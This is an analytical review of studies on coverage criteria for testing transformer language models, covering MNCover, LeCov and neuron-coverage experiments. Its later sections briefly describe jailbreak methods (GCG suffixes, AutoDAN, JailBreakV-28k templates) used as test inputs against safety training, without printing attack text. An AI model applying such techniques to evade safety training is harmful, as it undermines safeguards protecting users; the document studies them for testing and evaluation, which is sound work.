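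Because units are tied to positions, a suite of short sentences can't score high unless the tester also counts the padding after each sentence. A ten-token sentence occupies only 10 of the 128 positions and 100 of the 16,384 position pairs. Adding "Honestly" to the front of a sentence also moves every later word to a new position, where it covers different units.

### How the masks choose words and pairs

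Most of these units have little to do with any one task, so Sekhon and colleagues try to leave out the words and word pairs that don't affect the model's predictions. They insert an extra layer after the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words) and keep the model's own weights fixed. The layer learns a probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary and each pair of words. Training penalises it for changing the model's predictions and for keeping too many pairs. It also pulls every probability towards 50%, so a probability ends up far from 50% only if training on the data moves it there. MNCover then ignores any bin that a test reaches only through a masked word or pair.

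The made-up example below has one head and two bins per weight, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up. It leaves out the word-level neurons.

| Weight | "Crew was great" | "Food was great" |
|---|---|---|
| noun to noun | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| noun to "was" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| noun to "great" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "was" to noun | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "was" to "was" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "was" to "great" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "great" to noun | 0.7 | 0.8 |
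| "great" to "was" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "great" to "great" | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first sentence reaches 9 of 18 bins, or 50%. The second reaches one new bin, for the attention weight from "was" to itself, and raises the score to 55.6%. If the mask keeps only the pairs that join "great" to a noun, the first sentence reaches 2 of 18 bins, or 11.1%, and the second adds none. With that mask, a tester who keeps only the tests that raise coverage would drop the second sentence.

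With the extra layer, the models gave the same answer as before on 97.4% to 99.8% of test inputs, so the masks keep most of what the models use. But they also preserve the models' mistakes. If a sentiment classifier wrongly ignores the word "barely", the mask will probably drop that word, and tests of "barely" will look redundant.

### Cutting CheckList suites

Sekhon and colleagues tried the method on CheckList, a way of testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020. CheckList uses only the software's inputs and outputs. The tester picks one ability at a time, such as coping with typos, and generates many sentences from templates or small edits. Each set comes with an expectation, such as the answer staying the same when a name changes, and an answer that violates it is a failure. CheckList doesn't specify how many sentences are enough, and many of them are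 near-copies. In Sekhon and colleagues' illustration, the method keeps "I liked the cabin crew" and drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft", because all three activate the same attention neurons.

They filtered tests of 23 abilities in classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, on BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook trained differently). On BERT, they also filtered nine sets of tests of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They tried ten thresholds for how much coverage a test had to add. Changes in failure rate below are percentage-point differences from the full suite.

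| Model and task | Filter | Tests removed | Failure rate, best threshold | Failure rate, average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | MNCover | 63.6% | +13.8 | +1.6 |
| BERT, reviews | Cover | 63.0% | +13.5 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa, reviews | MNCover | 63.0% | +7.3 | −1.9 |
| RoBERTa, reviews | Cover | 63.0% | +6.7 | −1.1 |
| BERT, question pairs | MNCover | 88.9% | +6.2 | −0.3 |
| BERT, question pairs | Cover | 88.9% | +6.0 | −1.0 |

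The masks make almost no difference. Sekhon and colleagues' main claim, that the filter cuts test suites by more than 60% and raises the failure rate, is based on the best-threshold column. They did not compare the filter with random cuts, but a random cut leaves the failure rate unchanged on average, so the last column is the fairer test. There, the filter was slightly better than random on one of the three and slightly worse on the other two.

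The result at the best of ten thresholds is a poor guide because strict thresholds leave very few tests. For question pairs in which one first name changes, the filter removed 98.2% of the tests, which leaves about four if the suite had 200. The failure rate rose from 63% to 100% at the best threshold, but four tests drawn at random from that suite would all fail about one time in six. On the name-change tests for film reviews, BERT's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 100% at one threshold but averaged 7.6% across the other nine.

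Sekhon and colleagues also write that the filter retains failing tests, but a failure rate can't show this. When they changed place names in film reviews, the filter removed 86.9% of the tests, and BERT's average failure rate stayed near 8%. For every 1,000 original tests, roughly 11 of the 87 failing tests remain. On question pairs with a changed location, BERT failed 5% of the full suite but none of the tests the filter kept, at any threshold.

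Losing failing tests is acceptable if the remaining tests reveal the same faults, but Sekhon and colleagues didn't count distinct faults. The filter also saves less work than the smaller number of tests suggests, because the tester has to run each test through the model to measure its coverage, and the model's answer already shows whether the test failed. A smaller suite helps mainly when the tester wants to reuse it on later models or when people have to read the results.

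### Generating tests and adding training data

In another experiment, Sekhon and colleagues generated tests from training sentences and measured how many they needed to reach a given coverage. Dropping only the tests that added no coverage removed 28.8%, and the strictest threshold removed 97.2%. The filter is bound to remove some tests because it keeps only those that raise coverage. The experiment didn't measure failures.

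They also measured MNCover on three sets of tests from Dynabench, a benchmark that people built in rounds of increasing difficulty. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With about 1,000 tests per round, coverage rose only slightly with difficulty, from 17.5% to 17.9% to 18.1%. All three rounds together reached 18.5%. Sekhon and colleagues attribute the low scores to the size of the model, a 24-layer RoBERTa.

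To generate training data, they used a greedy search. It applies two random changes to a sentence, such as swapping a word for a synonym or inserting a typo, and keeps the result if coverage rises and the meaning stays close to the original. They added these sentences to BERT's training data and retrained the model.

| Task | No added data | Random changes | MNCover-guided changes | Examples added |
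|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.22% | 90.45% | 90.41% | 6,541 |
| Question pairs | 90.91% | 90.96% | 91.03% | 14,005 |

Both kinds of added data raise accuracy slightly. Coverage-guided changes do a little worse than random changes on one task and a little better on the other, so the experiment gives no reason to use coverage for choosing added training data.

### LeCov: one number per head

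MNCover would be hard to use on a large language model because there are so many attention weights. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers and computes about 128 million weights for a 500-token prompt. Recording the normal range of every neuron is also impractical. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), the hidden states for 8,000 queries, only 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes.

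Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, use the output of each attention head instead of its weights. That output is a mixture of vectors from the tokens the head can draw on, blended in proportion to the weights. At each step of the model's answer, they reduce the output to a single statistic, cut the range of possible values into k sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. With A as the set of heads, the score is

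Σₐ (number of head a's sections that some test reaches at some step) / (k · |A|)

Because the number of heads is fixed, the number of units no longer depends on the length of the input. The four attention criteria use the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how much the extremes stand out). LeCov also has three neuron criteria and two uncertainty criteria. The *Journal of Systems and Software* published it in 2025.

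Xie and colleagues first checked whether the scores change with the variety of the tests. For each test set, they took 100 questions from one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models, and altered them to make 1,000 tests. The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B.

| Criterion | What it counts | One category | All categories |
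|---|---|---|---|
| KMAC | sections of the mean of each head's output | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| KVAC | sections of its variance | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| KKAC | sections of its kurtosis | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| KSAC | sections of its skewness | 9.2% | 19.1% |
| IHNC | neurons above a threshold at some step | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| ITNC | neurons among the top k of their layer at some step | 18.8% | 32.1% |
| FHNC | neurons above a threshold at more than r steps of one answer | 70.1% | 77.6% |
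| KMEC | sections of the entropy of the next-token probabilities | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| KMLC | sections of the average likelihood of the output | 32.5% | 57.0% |

All nine scores rise even though the suite size is fixed, which is better evidence of sensitivity to variety than most coverage papers offer. Scores sometimes dip along the way, as when KVAC on LLaMA2-13B fell from 7.5% with one category to 7.1% with two.

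The four statistics discard a lot of information. Swapping two numbers in a head's output leaves the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis unchanged, though later layers may treat the two outputs quite differently. It's also unclear how finely Xie and colleagues measured attention. They say a head in LLaMA-7B outputs 4,096 numbers, but that is the width of the whole attention layer, and each of its 32 heads produces 128.

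### Ranking and generating tests with LeCov

Xie and colleagues then ranked prompts by how much each one covers on its own, with budgets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the prompts. They tested LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. They counted a failure when other models judged an answer untruthful on the question sets TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, or a continuation toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

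The LeCov paper scores rankings by mean absolute error, where lower is better, but gives no formula for it. On the toxicity data it always equals the mean squared error, as happens when every error is 0 or 1, so the score is probably the share of chosen prompts that didn't cause a failure.

No group of criteria is best for every model and dataset. On NQ-Open with Vicuna, the neuron criterion FHNC had an error of 0.48, while the best attention criterion did no better than random choice, at about 0.56. On the same dataset with LLaMA2-7B, the attention criterion KSAC had an error of about 0.52, and the neuron criteria about 0.6. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B, the uncertainty criterion KMLC did best, at 0.41. Xie and colleagues count seven pairs of model and dataset in which an attention criterion had the lowest error. As with reversed NC, a tester would need labelled failures to know which of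 the nine criteria to use on a new model.

The comparison also lacks a control for length. A long answer gives each head more chances to reach a new section, so ranking by LeCov may partly be ranking by length. Longer answers also have more room for a false statement, so ranking by length alone might have done as well. None of the baselines (random choice, DeepGini and two similar confidence scores) tests this possibility.

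The results for generating tests are stronger. The program keeps a queue of inputs that raised coverage, as DeepStellar's search does, and alters prompts by deleting, inserting, swapping or replacing words or adding punctuation. One baseline adds prompts to the queue at random, and the other two are versions of AutoDAN, a tool that evolves prompts to get past a model's safety training. Averaged over the four datasets, 76% of LeCov's tests caused failures on LLaMA2-7B and 49% on Vicuna, compared with 57% and 43% for the baselines. On NQ-Open with LLaMA2-7B, the failure rate was 86% with guidance by IHNC and 60% with the random queue.

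The 26-point gap is substantial, and the random queue is the right control because it uses the same kinds of changes without coverage guidance. AutoDAN is a less natural baseline for trivia questions, since it was designed for a different kind of failure. However, a question that has lost its key word may have no correct answer, and coverage guidance could favour the most garbled questions.

It is also surprising that IHNC was the best criterion on six of eight model-dataset pairs, because 1,000 tests from a single category had already covered 83% to 91% of its units. Once a search nears full coverage, it can add few new prompts to its queue. The published algorithm would then run out of prompts, so the actual program must do something else, which may affect the failure rate as much as coverage does.

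### Whether attention adds anything

Neither Sekhon and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compared the failures found by equal-sized test suites selected with and without attention units, which could show whether those units are worth counting. MNCover always combines attention with word-level neurons, and the paper has no run with λ at zero. Xie and colleagues measured LeCov's groups of criteria separately but did not test whether adding attention to the neuron criteria finds more failures. In test generation, attention criteria were best on at most two of the eight pairs, because IHNC was best on the other six. The ranking results are more favourable to attention, but they lack the control for length.

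The closest comparison is in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, which examines the outputs of attention layers, not the attention weights. It starts with 1,500 ordinary questions and compares how much coverage rises after adding either 500 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) or 500 paraphrases. Across four models, the jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage by 6.0 to 19.3 percentage points more than the paraphrases did on attention layers, and by 0.8 to 4.3 points more on feed-forward layers.

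Part of that gap may come from how much was left to cover. On Pythia-12B, the ordinary questions had already covered 93% of the feed-forward neurons but only 53% of the attention neurons. For TKNC, the starting values were closer on three of the four models. Attention layers still responded more strongly on three models under TKNC, by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat the feed-forward layers responded more strongly, with 21.1 points against 11.7 for attention.

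## A 2026 controlled test of neuron coverage on transformer language models

If coverage has much to do with failures, adding 5,000 failing inputs to a test suite should raise the suite's coverage score more than adding 5,000 similar inputs that the model answers correctly. Ren and colleagues tested this on transformers with the older neuron criteria, and most scores rose by almost the same amount in both cases. They also tested whether coverage helps a search for failures and whether it reflects the variety of a suite, which it did much better than it separated failing inputs from correct ones.

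### What counts as a neuron

Ren and colleagues used six models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact version of BERT) are encoder-only transformers, which process a whole text at once. GPT-2 and Llama-2 are decoder-only transformers, which generate text one token at a time. T5 is an encoder-decoder, which processes the input with its encoder and generates the output with its decoder. The classification tasks covered news topics (AGNews), film reviews (IMDB), Quora question pairs (QQP), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The generation tasks were translation and summarisation.

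Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each layer as neurons: the outputs of all attention heads, the same outputs after a matrix has mixed them, the units in the middle of the feed-forward block, and that block's final output. In BERT this gives 768 + 768 + 3,072 + 768 = 5,376 neurons per layer, or 64,512 in 12 layers. They leave out the attention weights and the vectors from which each head computes them, but suggest that future criteria should include those vectors, which may carry more information about errors.

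The study averages each neuron's outputs over the whole text before computing any score. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a misspelt word and 0 on the other 19 tokens of a question. Its average is 0.3, so the question covers it at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5. If one token above the threshold were enough, the question would cover it at both. Averaging removes the advantage of long texts, but it also reduces the effect of any single word on the score, and many failures in this study come from changing a few words.

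### The criteria they kept and dropped

The seven criteria are NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, its variant NLC+, and causality-aware coverage (CC), which Ji, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2023 for image classifiers. CC treats each connection between neurons in adjacent layers as an edge, and counts it as covered if a statistical test on the test suite's activations detects that one neuron influences the other. Ren and colleagues applied CC to only three layers, which earlier work had found to be enough.

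The test excluded other criteria mainly because they require too much computation. Path coverage, for example, counts on-off patterns along chains of neurons in consecutive layers, and three layers of 768 neurons contain 453 million chains with eight patterns each. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other test, so 5,000 tests need about 25 million comparisons, each across the whole network. Two other criteria trace backwards how much each neuron contributed to the answer, which requires access to the weights and gradients.

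The case for dropping the top-k criteria, TKNC and TKNP, is much weaker. By Ren and colleagues' own formulas, TKNC needs roughly 7,400 steps per test for a layer of 768 neurons, because it only has to sort the outputs. NLC, which they kept, needs about 295,000. Their storage estimate for the top-k criteria allows for every possible pattern, although 5,000 tests can produce at most 5,000 patterns per layer. So it's unclear why they left out TKNC, and the study doesn't show how it would have performed. The results also don't extend to MNCover or LeCov, since none of the seven criteria was designed for transformers.

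### Neuron coverage fills up early

The main experiment starts with 5,000 test inputs that the model answers correctly, spread evenly across the classes. These inputs alone achieve almost full coverage on some criteria. The table shows averages over the classification tasks.

| Criterion | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| NC, threshold 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
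| NC, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
| KMNC, k = 10 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 87.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| NBC | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

At a threshold of 0.25, NC on BERT is saturated, so inputs that cause failures cannot raise it. In a separate experiment, 2,500 inputs from a single class, such as positive reviews, covered 99.9% of BERT's neurons at this threshold, 97.3% of T5's and 95.8% of Llama-2's. A tester could therefore reach 95% coverage on any of the three models without trying a negative review.

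A higher threshold leaves the score more room to rise: at 0.75, the same single-class suite covers 59.0% of BERT's neurons. But the right threshold depends on the model, since 0.5 is nearly useless on BERT but leaves 40% of Llama-2's neurons uncovered. Ren and colleagues recommend tuning thresholds by hand. A tester could do this by checking that the score can still rise, though this wouldn't show whether the uncovered neurons have anything to do with failures.

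### Failures against harmless noise

To test this, Ren and colleagues made two altered copies of the 5,000 inputs. For the noise set, they changed characters or words and kept only versions that the model still answered correctly. For the failure set, they used three existing attack tools, which change characters (DeepWordBug), words (TextFooler) or both (TextBugger) until the model answers incorrectly. In their example, the model still labels a pair of questions "not equivalent" when "How" becomes "Htow", but switches to "equivalent" when "medicine" becomes "medicwne". Adding either set to the originals gives a suite of 10,000 inputs, so suite size can't explain a difference between the two suites.

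Adding failures raised NBC on Llama-2 from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on the attack. Harmless noise raised it nearly as much, so the rise from failures is weak evidence that coverage is useful. The next table gives the rise in percentage points over the original 5,000 inputs, averaged by type of model.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: failures | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: failures | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: failures |
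|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On decoder-only models, noise accounts for 98% of the rise in NBC. A tester who sees the score jump by 22 points can't tell whether the new inputs contain 5,000 failures or none. Over all criteria, settings and model types, the published rises differ by an average of 0.23 points. (Ren and colleagues give the gap as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in others, and their printed totals don't match the rows of their own table. The conclusion is the same with any of these figures.)

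The gap is small but probably real. Using five random subsamples per setting, Ren and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 26 cases they could test. In one of the other ten, on encoder-decoder models, NBC rose more with noise than with failures, yet their test of whether failures raise it more gave a p-value of 0.064. A one-sided test should have given a value above 0.5.

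The strongest evidence for coverage comes from neuron coverage (NC) with a threshold of 0.75 on decoder-only models, where failures raised NC by 4.1 points and noise raised it by only 1.9. The difference nearly disappears on the other two types of model. Even on decoder-only models, it may come from the amount of editing rather than the failures themselves. The attacks search for words that strongly affect the model's output and keep changing the text until the answer flips, and Ren and colleagues don't report matching the number of changed words in the noise set.

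They conclude that coverage rises mainly because the suite gains new samples. For NBC, the kind of sample seems to matter more than the number. The study never adds 5,000 fresh, unaltered inputs, but its class-balance experiment includes a similar test. Going from 2,500 to 5,000 ordinary inputs of one class raised NBC by only 1.4 points on Llama-2, 2.1 on BERT and 4.2 on T5, while misspelt or reworded text raised it by about 20. That comparison is rough, because more inputs of the same class add less novelty than inputs from all classes would. Still, NBC seems to rise mostly with text that looks unlike the training data, whether or not the model handles that text correctly.

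Yuan and colleagues had found much the same on image classifiers. They took 1,000 test images and added attack-style changes that left the answers correct. With one attack (CW), these images raised the NBC of a ResNet classifier by 3.33%, while 10,000 ordinary test images didn't raise it at all. In every setting, the altered images scored above zero on NLC but below the ordinary ones, as Yuan and colleagues expected. Part of that success could be the suite-size effect, because the ordinary set was ten times larger. Ren and colleagues' test is cleaner because its sets were equal in size.

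Inputs that a model answers correctly can still be useful tests, so a rise in coverage caused by noise isn't necessarily misleading. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 mutants, which are versions of an image classifier with deliberately planted faults. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and altered images that the original classifier answered correctly exposed 46. But those images were altered by attacks, which push images towards the point where the classifier's answer changes, and random typos may not have that effect.

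### Why NLC falls

NLC is built on variance, which shrinks when new values land close to the average. If a neuron has mean μ and variance σ² over n tests, adding one test with output x gives

new variance = σ² · n / (n + 1) + (x − μ)² · n / (n + 1)²

This is lower than σ² whenever

|x − μ| < σ · √((n + 1) / n)

With 5,000 tests, a new value lowers the variance if it falls within about one standard deviation of the mean, as about two thirds of new values do if the outputs follow a bell curve. Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, but this makes no practical difference with this many tests. The covariance between two neurons shrinks in the same way unless the new test moves both far from their means.

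Adding failures lowered NLC in all 13 published combinations of model, attack and task type. On Llama-2's classification tasks, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. Noise also lowered it. A tester relying on NLC would conclude that adding 5,000 failures had made the suite worse.

NLC+ skips any input that would lower the score, much as Yuan and colleagues recommended, so adding failures after the original inputs can't lower it. But NLC+ fell in four of the 13 combinations, so the runs must have used a different order or a different sample of inputs. On encoder-only and decoder-only models, noise raised NLC+ slightly more than failures did, but no difference between noise and failures was statistically significant for either version.

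### Variety

Coverage does much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original inputs with two suites of near-copies, which they made by repeatedly altering each text in a small subset of the originals. One suite had 5,000 texts and the other was several times larger. (They give the subset as 10% of the originals, or 500 texts, in one place and as 100 texts in another.) They expected the originals to score highest, then the larger suite of copies, then the smaller one.

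On Llama-2, NBC was 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3%, in the expected order. The originals scored 19 points higher than the equal-sized suite of copies, while failures and noise differed by half a point. The larger suite also scored below the originals, so variety mattered more than size.

| Criterion | Correct order, classification | Correct order, generation |
|---|---|---|
| NC (three thresholds) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
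| KMNC (three values of k) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| NBC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| SNAC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| CC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| NLC | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| NLC+ | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The criteria put the three suites in the right order in 43 of 55 cases. The abstract reports 26 of 33, which covers only the classification tasks. The later summary reports 44 of 56, although the generation tasks add only 22 cases. The published count also wrongly includes NLC+ on T5 as a success. NLC+ scored 0.479 there for the originals and 0.481 for the larger suite of copies, which is the wrong order. The criteria other than NLC and NLC+ got 40 of 45 cases right, while those two together got three of ten. Random scores would put three suites in the right order one time in six.

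This is nearly the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found with shuffled film reviews, where NLC did better than the older criteria. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Shuffling words produces nonsense, whereas Ren and colleagues made small changes that keep the text readable. Averaging over tokens probably also matters, because it makes slightly different versions of a text look alike. Without it, each changed word could activate new neurons.

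Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind both experiments, that a suite built from a few originals is always less varied. They added white noise to 100 images from an image test set until they had a suite as large as the full set, then compared the overall distributions of neuron outputs. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images diverged from the full set by only about 0.00006, while copies of 100 similar images diverged about 200 times as much. Whether a suite counts as varied therefore depends on the measure. Ren and colleagues' result shows, more narrowly, that coverage can often detect near-copies.

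Randomness also limits how precisely testers can interpret these scores. With k at 50, KMNC on Llama-2 was 87.9% for the smaller suite of copies and 86.8% for the larger one. KMNC can't fall when inputs are added to a suite, so the two suites must have used different texts or alterations. That difference moved the score by at least 1.1 points, several times the average gap between failures and noise.

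A tester might also find near-copies by comparing the texts, without recording neuron activations. The study has no such baseline, so it doesn't show whether the activations help beyond that.

### Class balance

The other test of variety compares 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Ren and colleagues expected coverage to rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 cases. On Llama-2, NBC rose from 31.3% to 32.7% to 45.0%. Two of the three exceptions are NC on BERT at low thresholds, where the score was already at or near 100%. The third is NLC+ on Llama-2, which fell slightly when the number of single-class inputs doubled.

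This test probably covered only two of the four classification tasks. AGNews has four classes and 7,600 test articles, and SNLI has three classes and 10,000 test pairs, so neither has 5,000 test inputs in one class. The two-class suite also scored almost the same as the original balanced suite, as one would expect if every task covered had two classes.

The model answers every input in these suites correctly, so the rise of more than 12 points in NBC on Llama-2 between two suites of the same size occurred without a failure in either. A tester can also measure class balance more easily by counting the predicted labels. Coverage might be more useful for free-text tasks, which have no classes to count, but Ren and colleagues ran this test only on classification.

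### Searching for failures with coverage

For the last experiment, Ren and colleagues altered 1,000 starting texts to produce 10,000 new ones, using synonyms, changes of tense and repetition. They avoided reordering words because "I saw a man with a telescope" and "I saw a telescope with a man" mean different things. The guided search works like DeepStellar's, with neuron coverage in place of abstract states. They guided it with only NC, NBC and SNAC because these take the least computation.

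| Search | Failures in 10,000 | Time for coverage | Drop in BLEU on generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | – | 7.11% |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation or summary matches a reference text, so a larger drop means worse output. The combined search found 456 more failures than random changes did, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The introduction gives 3.35% instead, which doesn't match any of the published results. NC alone added 15 failures, and two random runs would typically differ by more than that.

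Combining criteria gave a sizeable gain, but coverage may not be the cause. The random search alters only the starting texts, while the guided search also alters texts it has already altered, so changes can accumulate. A text with several changes is more likely to confuse the model or to mean something different. A search guided by three criteria keeps a text if any one of them rises, so it probably keeps the most texts and alters them the most often. NC is close to saturation at low thresholds, so a search guided by it would keep few texts, which could be why its results hardly differ from those of random changes. Ren and colleagues did not include a search that keeps texts at random, the control Xie and colleagues used in their LeCov experiment.

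The comparison also gives each search the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. At its failure rate of 15.89%, the random search would need about 2,870 more texts to find another 456 failures. If the 265 seconds are extra time, as the blank entry for random changes suggests, the random search would need to process only about 11 texts a second to catch up. On the generation tasks, the combined search took more than two hours.

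### Small models and manufactured failures

The newest model Ren and colleagues tested is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, from 2023. They argue that model size doesn't affect the results, because BERT, T5 and Llama-2 gave similar ones. But these models also differ in design, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of design. The models had also been trained further for each task, and a Llama-2 that sorts news articles into four topics is very different from a chatbot that can give false or harmful answers to any question.

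All the failures came from deliberate edits, which are small by design, so a failing text and a harmless one may produce nearly the same internal state. An ordinary mistake, such as misreading a sarcastic review, may involve a much more unusual internal state, and coverage could respond to it more strongly. Coverage could also respond less, since NC did much worse than chance in Weiss and Tonella's experiment on ranking film reviews, which used ordinary mistakes.

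Kim and colleagues complain that coverage research has rarely looked at ordinary mistakes. Ren and colleagues didn't look at them either, because they began by discarding every input the model got wrong. They could have compared ordinary mistakes with an equal number of ordinary correct answers. BERT got about 9% of question pairs wrong in Sekhon and colleagues' experiments, and at that rate the 40,000 test pairs in QQP would supply about 3,600 mistakes on unedited inputs.

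## Neuron coverage on chat models: normal questions against jailbreak prompts

Ren and colleagues compared failing and harmless inputs that differed by a few letters or words. Jailbreak prompts, which try to get past a model's safety training, should be easier for coverage to pick out because they look very different from ordinary questions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Coverage Criteria in Large Language Models*, measured how much such prompts raise coverage under the older neuron criteria. They presented a revised version, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, at a software engineering conference in April 2025.

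### Four kinds of query

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether a model's hidden states differ between kinds of query at all. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 200 queries of each of four kinds:

- ordinary questions from Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of everyday instructions
- paraphrases of those questions, written by GPT-4
- plain harmful requests from a set called AdvBench, which the model should refuse
- harmful requests followed by a string of characters that an automated search (GCG) had found to make the model comply

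K-means clustering of the model's hidden states from blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 put the ordinary questions and their paraphrases in the same cluster in all four blocks. Each block is an attention layer plus a feed-forward layer, and block 31 is the last. The plain harmful requests and the attacks also shared a cluster in block 4, but they moved apart in later blocks. By block 31 there were three clear groups: ordinary questions with their paraphrases, plain harmful requests, and attacks.

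Zhou and colleagues interpret the three groups as three behaviours: answering, refusing and being jailbroken. But each attack also contains a near-gibberish string that the plain requests lack, and these strings could separate the groups even if the model refused every attack. Attaching the same strings to ordinary questions would have tested this possibility.

### Which criteria can run on a language model

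Many coverage criteria need information from the training data, which is very large for a language model. Zhou and colleagues sorted the main criteria by whether a tester could use them.

| Criteria | Usable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NC, TKNC, TKNP, TFC | yes | they need only the test suite |
| NLC | yes | if the tester does not start it from training data |
| KMNC, NBC, SNAC | no | they need every neuron's range over all the training data |
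| Surprise coverage (three versions) | no | it compares each test with the neuron outputs for all the training data |
| Neuron path coverage, causality-aware coverage | no | their search for decision paths or causal links suits only small networks |

TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) counts clusters of a layer's outputs. An input adds to the score if its outputs lie further than a set distance from every cluster found so far.

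For the range criteria, the earlier figure of 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 queries is about 650 megabytes per query. At that rate, all the training data would take up about 2.6 million terabytes.

That figure overstates the storage problem for KMNC, NBC and SNAC, because a program can keep a running minimum and maximum for each neuron and discard the hidden states. The main obstacle is that the tester would still have to run the model over all of its training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Ren and colleagues ran these three criteria, and causality-aware coverage, on Llama-2. Since Meta hasn't released the original training data, the ranges in that study must have come from a smaller set. A tester can do the same, but "outside the range" then means outside the range of values seen on that smaller set.

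### Swapping 500 questions

The main experiment used OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. Zhou and colleagues started with 1,500 ordinary questions, then either added 500 other prompts or replaced 500 of the questions with them. The plain harmful requests and the jailbreak prompts both came from JailBreakV-28k, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with versions wrapped in attack templates.

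They measured coverage only at the last token of each prompt. Attention in these models lets that token's hidden state draw on the whole prompt. Measuring a single token also keeps long prompts from gaining coverage just by having more tokens.

The replacement suites are more useful because they all contain 1,500 prompts. The table gives the relative change in each score, averaged over the four models, when other prompts replace 500 of the ordinary questions. For example, a 10% rise takes a score from 0.50 to 0.55.

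| Criterion and layers | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, attention | −4.0% | −0.1% | +10.7% |
| NC, feed-forward | −3.6% | −1.2% | −0.5% |
| TKNC, attention | −5.6% | −1.0% | +5.6% |
| TKNC, feed-forward | −11.0% | −4.5% | +0.8% |
| TKNP, attention | −0.2% | −8.6% | −0.3% |
| TFC, attention | −5.6% | −6.6% | +15.9% |
| NLC, attention | +0.7% | −0.3% | +43.2% |

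On attention layers, paraphrases lower NC and TKNC scores and jailbreak prompts raise them, as Zhou and colleagues wanted. The researchers recommend these two criteria for that reason and because they gave the most stable results across models. On feed-forward layers, replacing ordinary questions with jailbreak prompts leaves coverage about the same.

The stability of NC is partly due to tuning. Zhou and colleagues set its threshold separately for each model, choosing the values that performed best (0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50).

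The large averages for TFC and NLC come mostly from OPT-125M, the smallest model, where jailbreak prompts raised TFC by 61.5% and NLC by 110.2%. On Llama-2, jailbreak prompts lowered TFC by 7.0% and raised NLC by only 4.8%. On Gemma, TFC produced about 1,416 clusters per block for 1,500 questions, so TFC was close to a count of the prompts.

TKNP with k = 1 behaved much the same on prompts as it had on images. On Llama-2's attention layers, the 1,500 ordinary questions gave 1,500 different patterns, and adding 500 jailbreak prompts gave 499 more. Adding 500 plain harmful requests instead gave only 370 more, the same number as on OPT-125M, so about 130 of those requests were probably repeats. This is plausible because one harmful request can have several attack versions in the dataset. If so, the table understates the coverage that plain harmful requests add, because their column contains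 fewer distinct prompts than the others.

### Layers, blocks and generated tokens

To compare parts of a model, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the rise from adding 500 paraphrases from the rise from adding 500 jailbreak prompts:

RCG = max((C_attack − C_paraphrase) / C_normal, 0)

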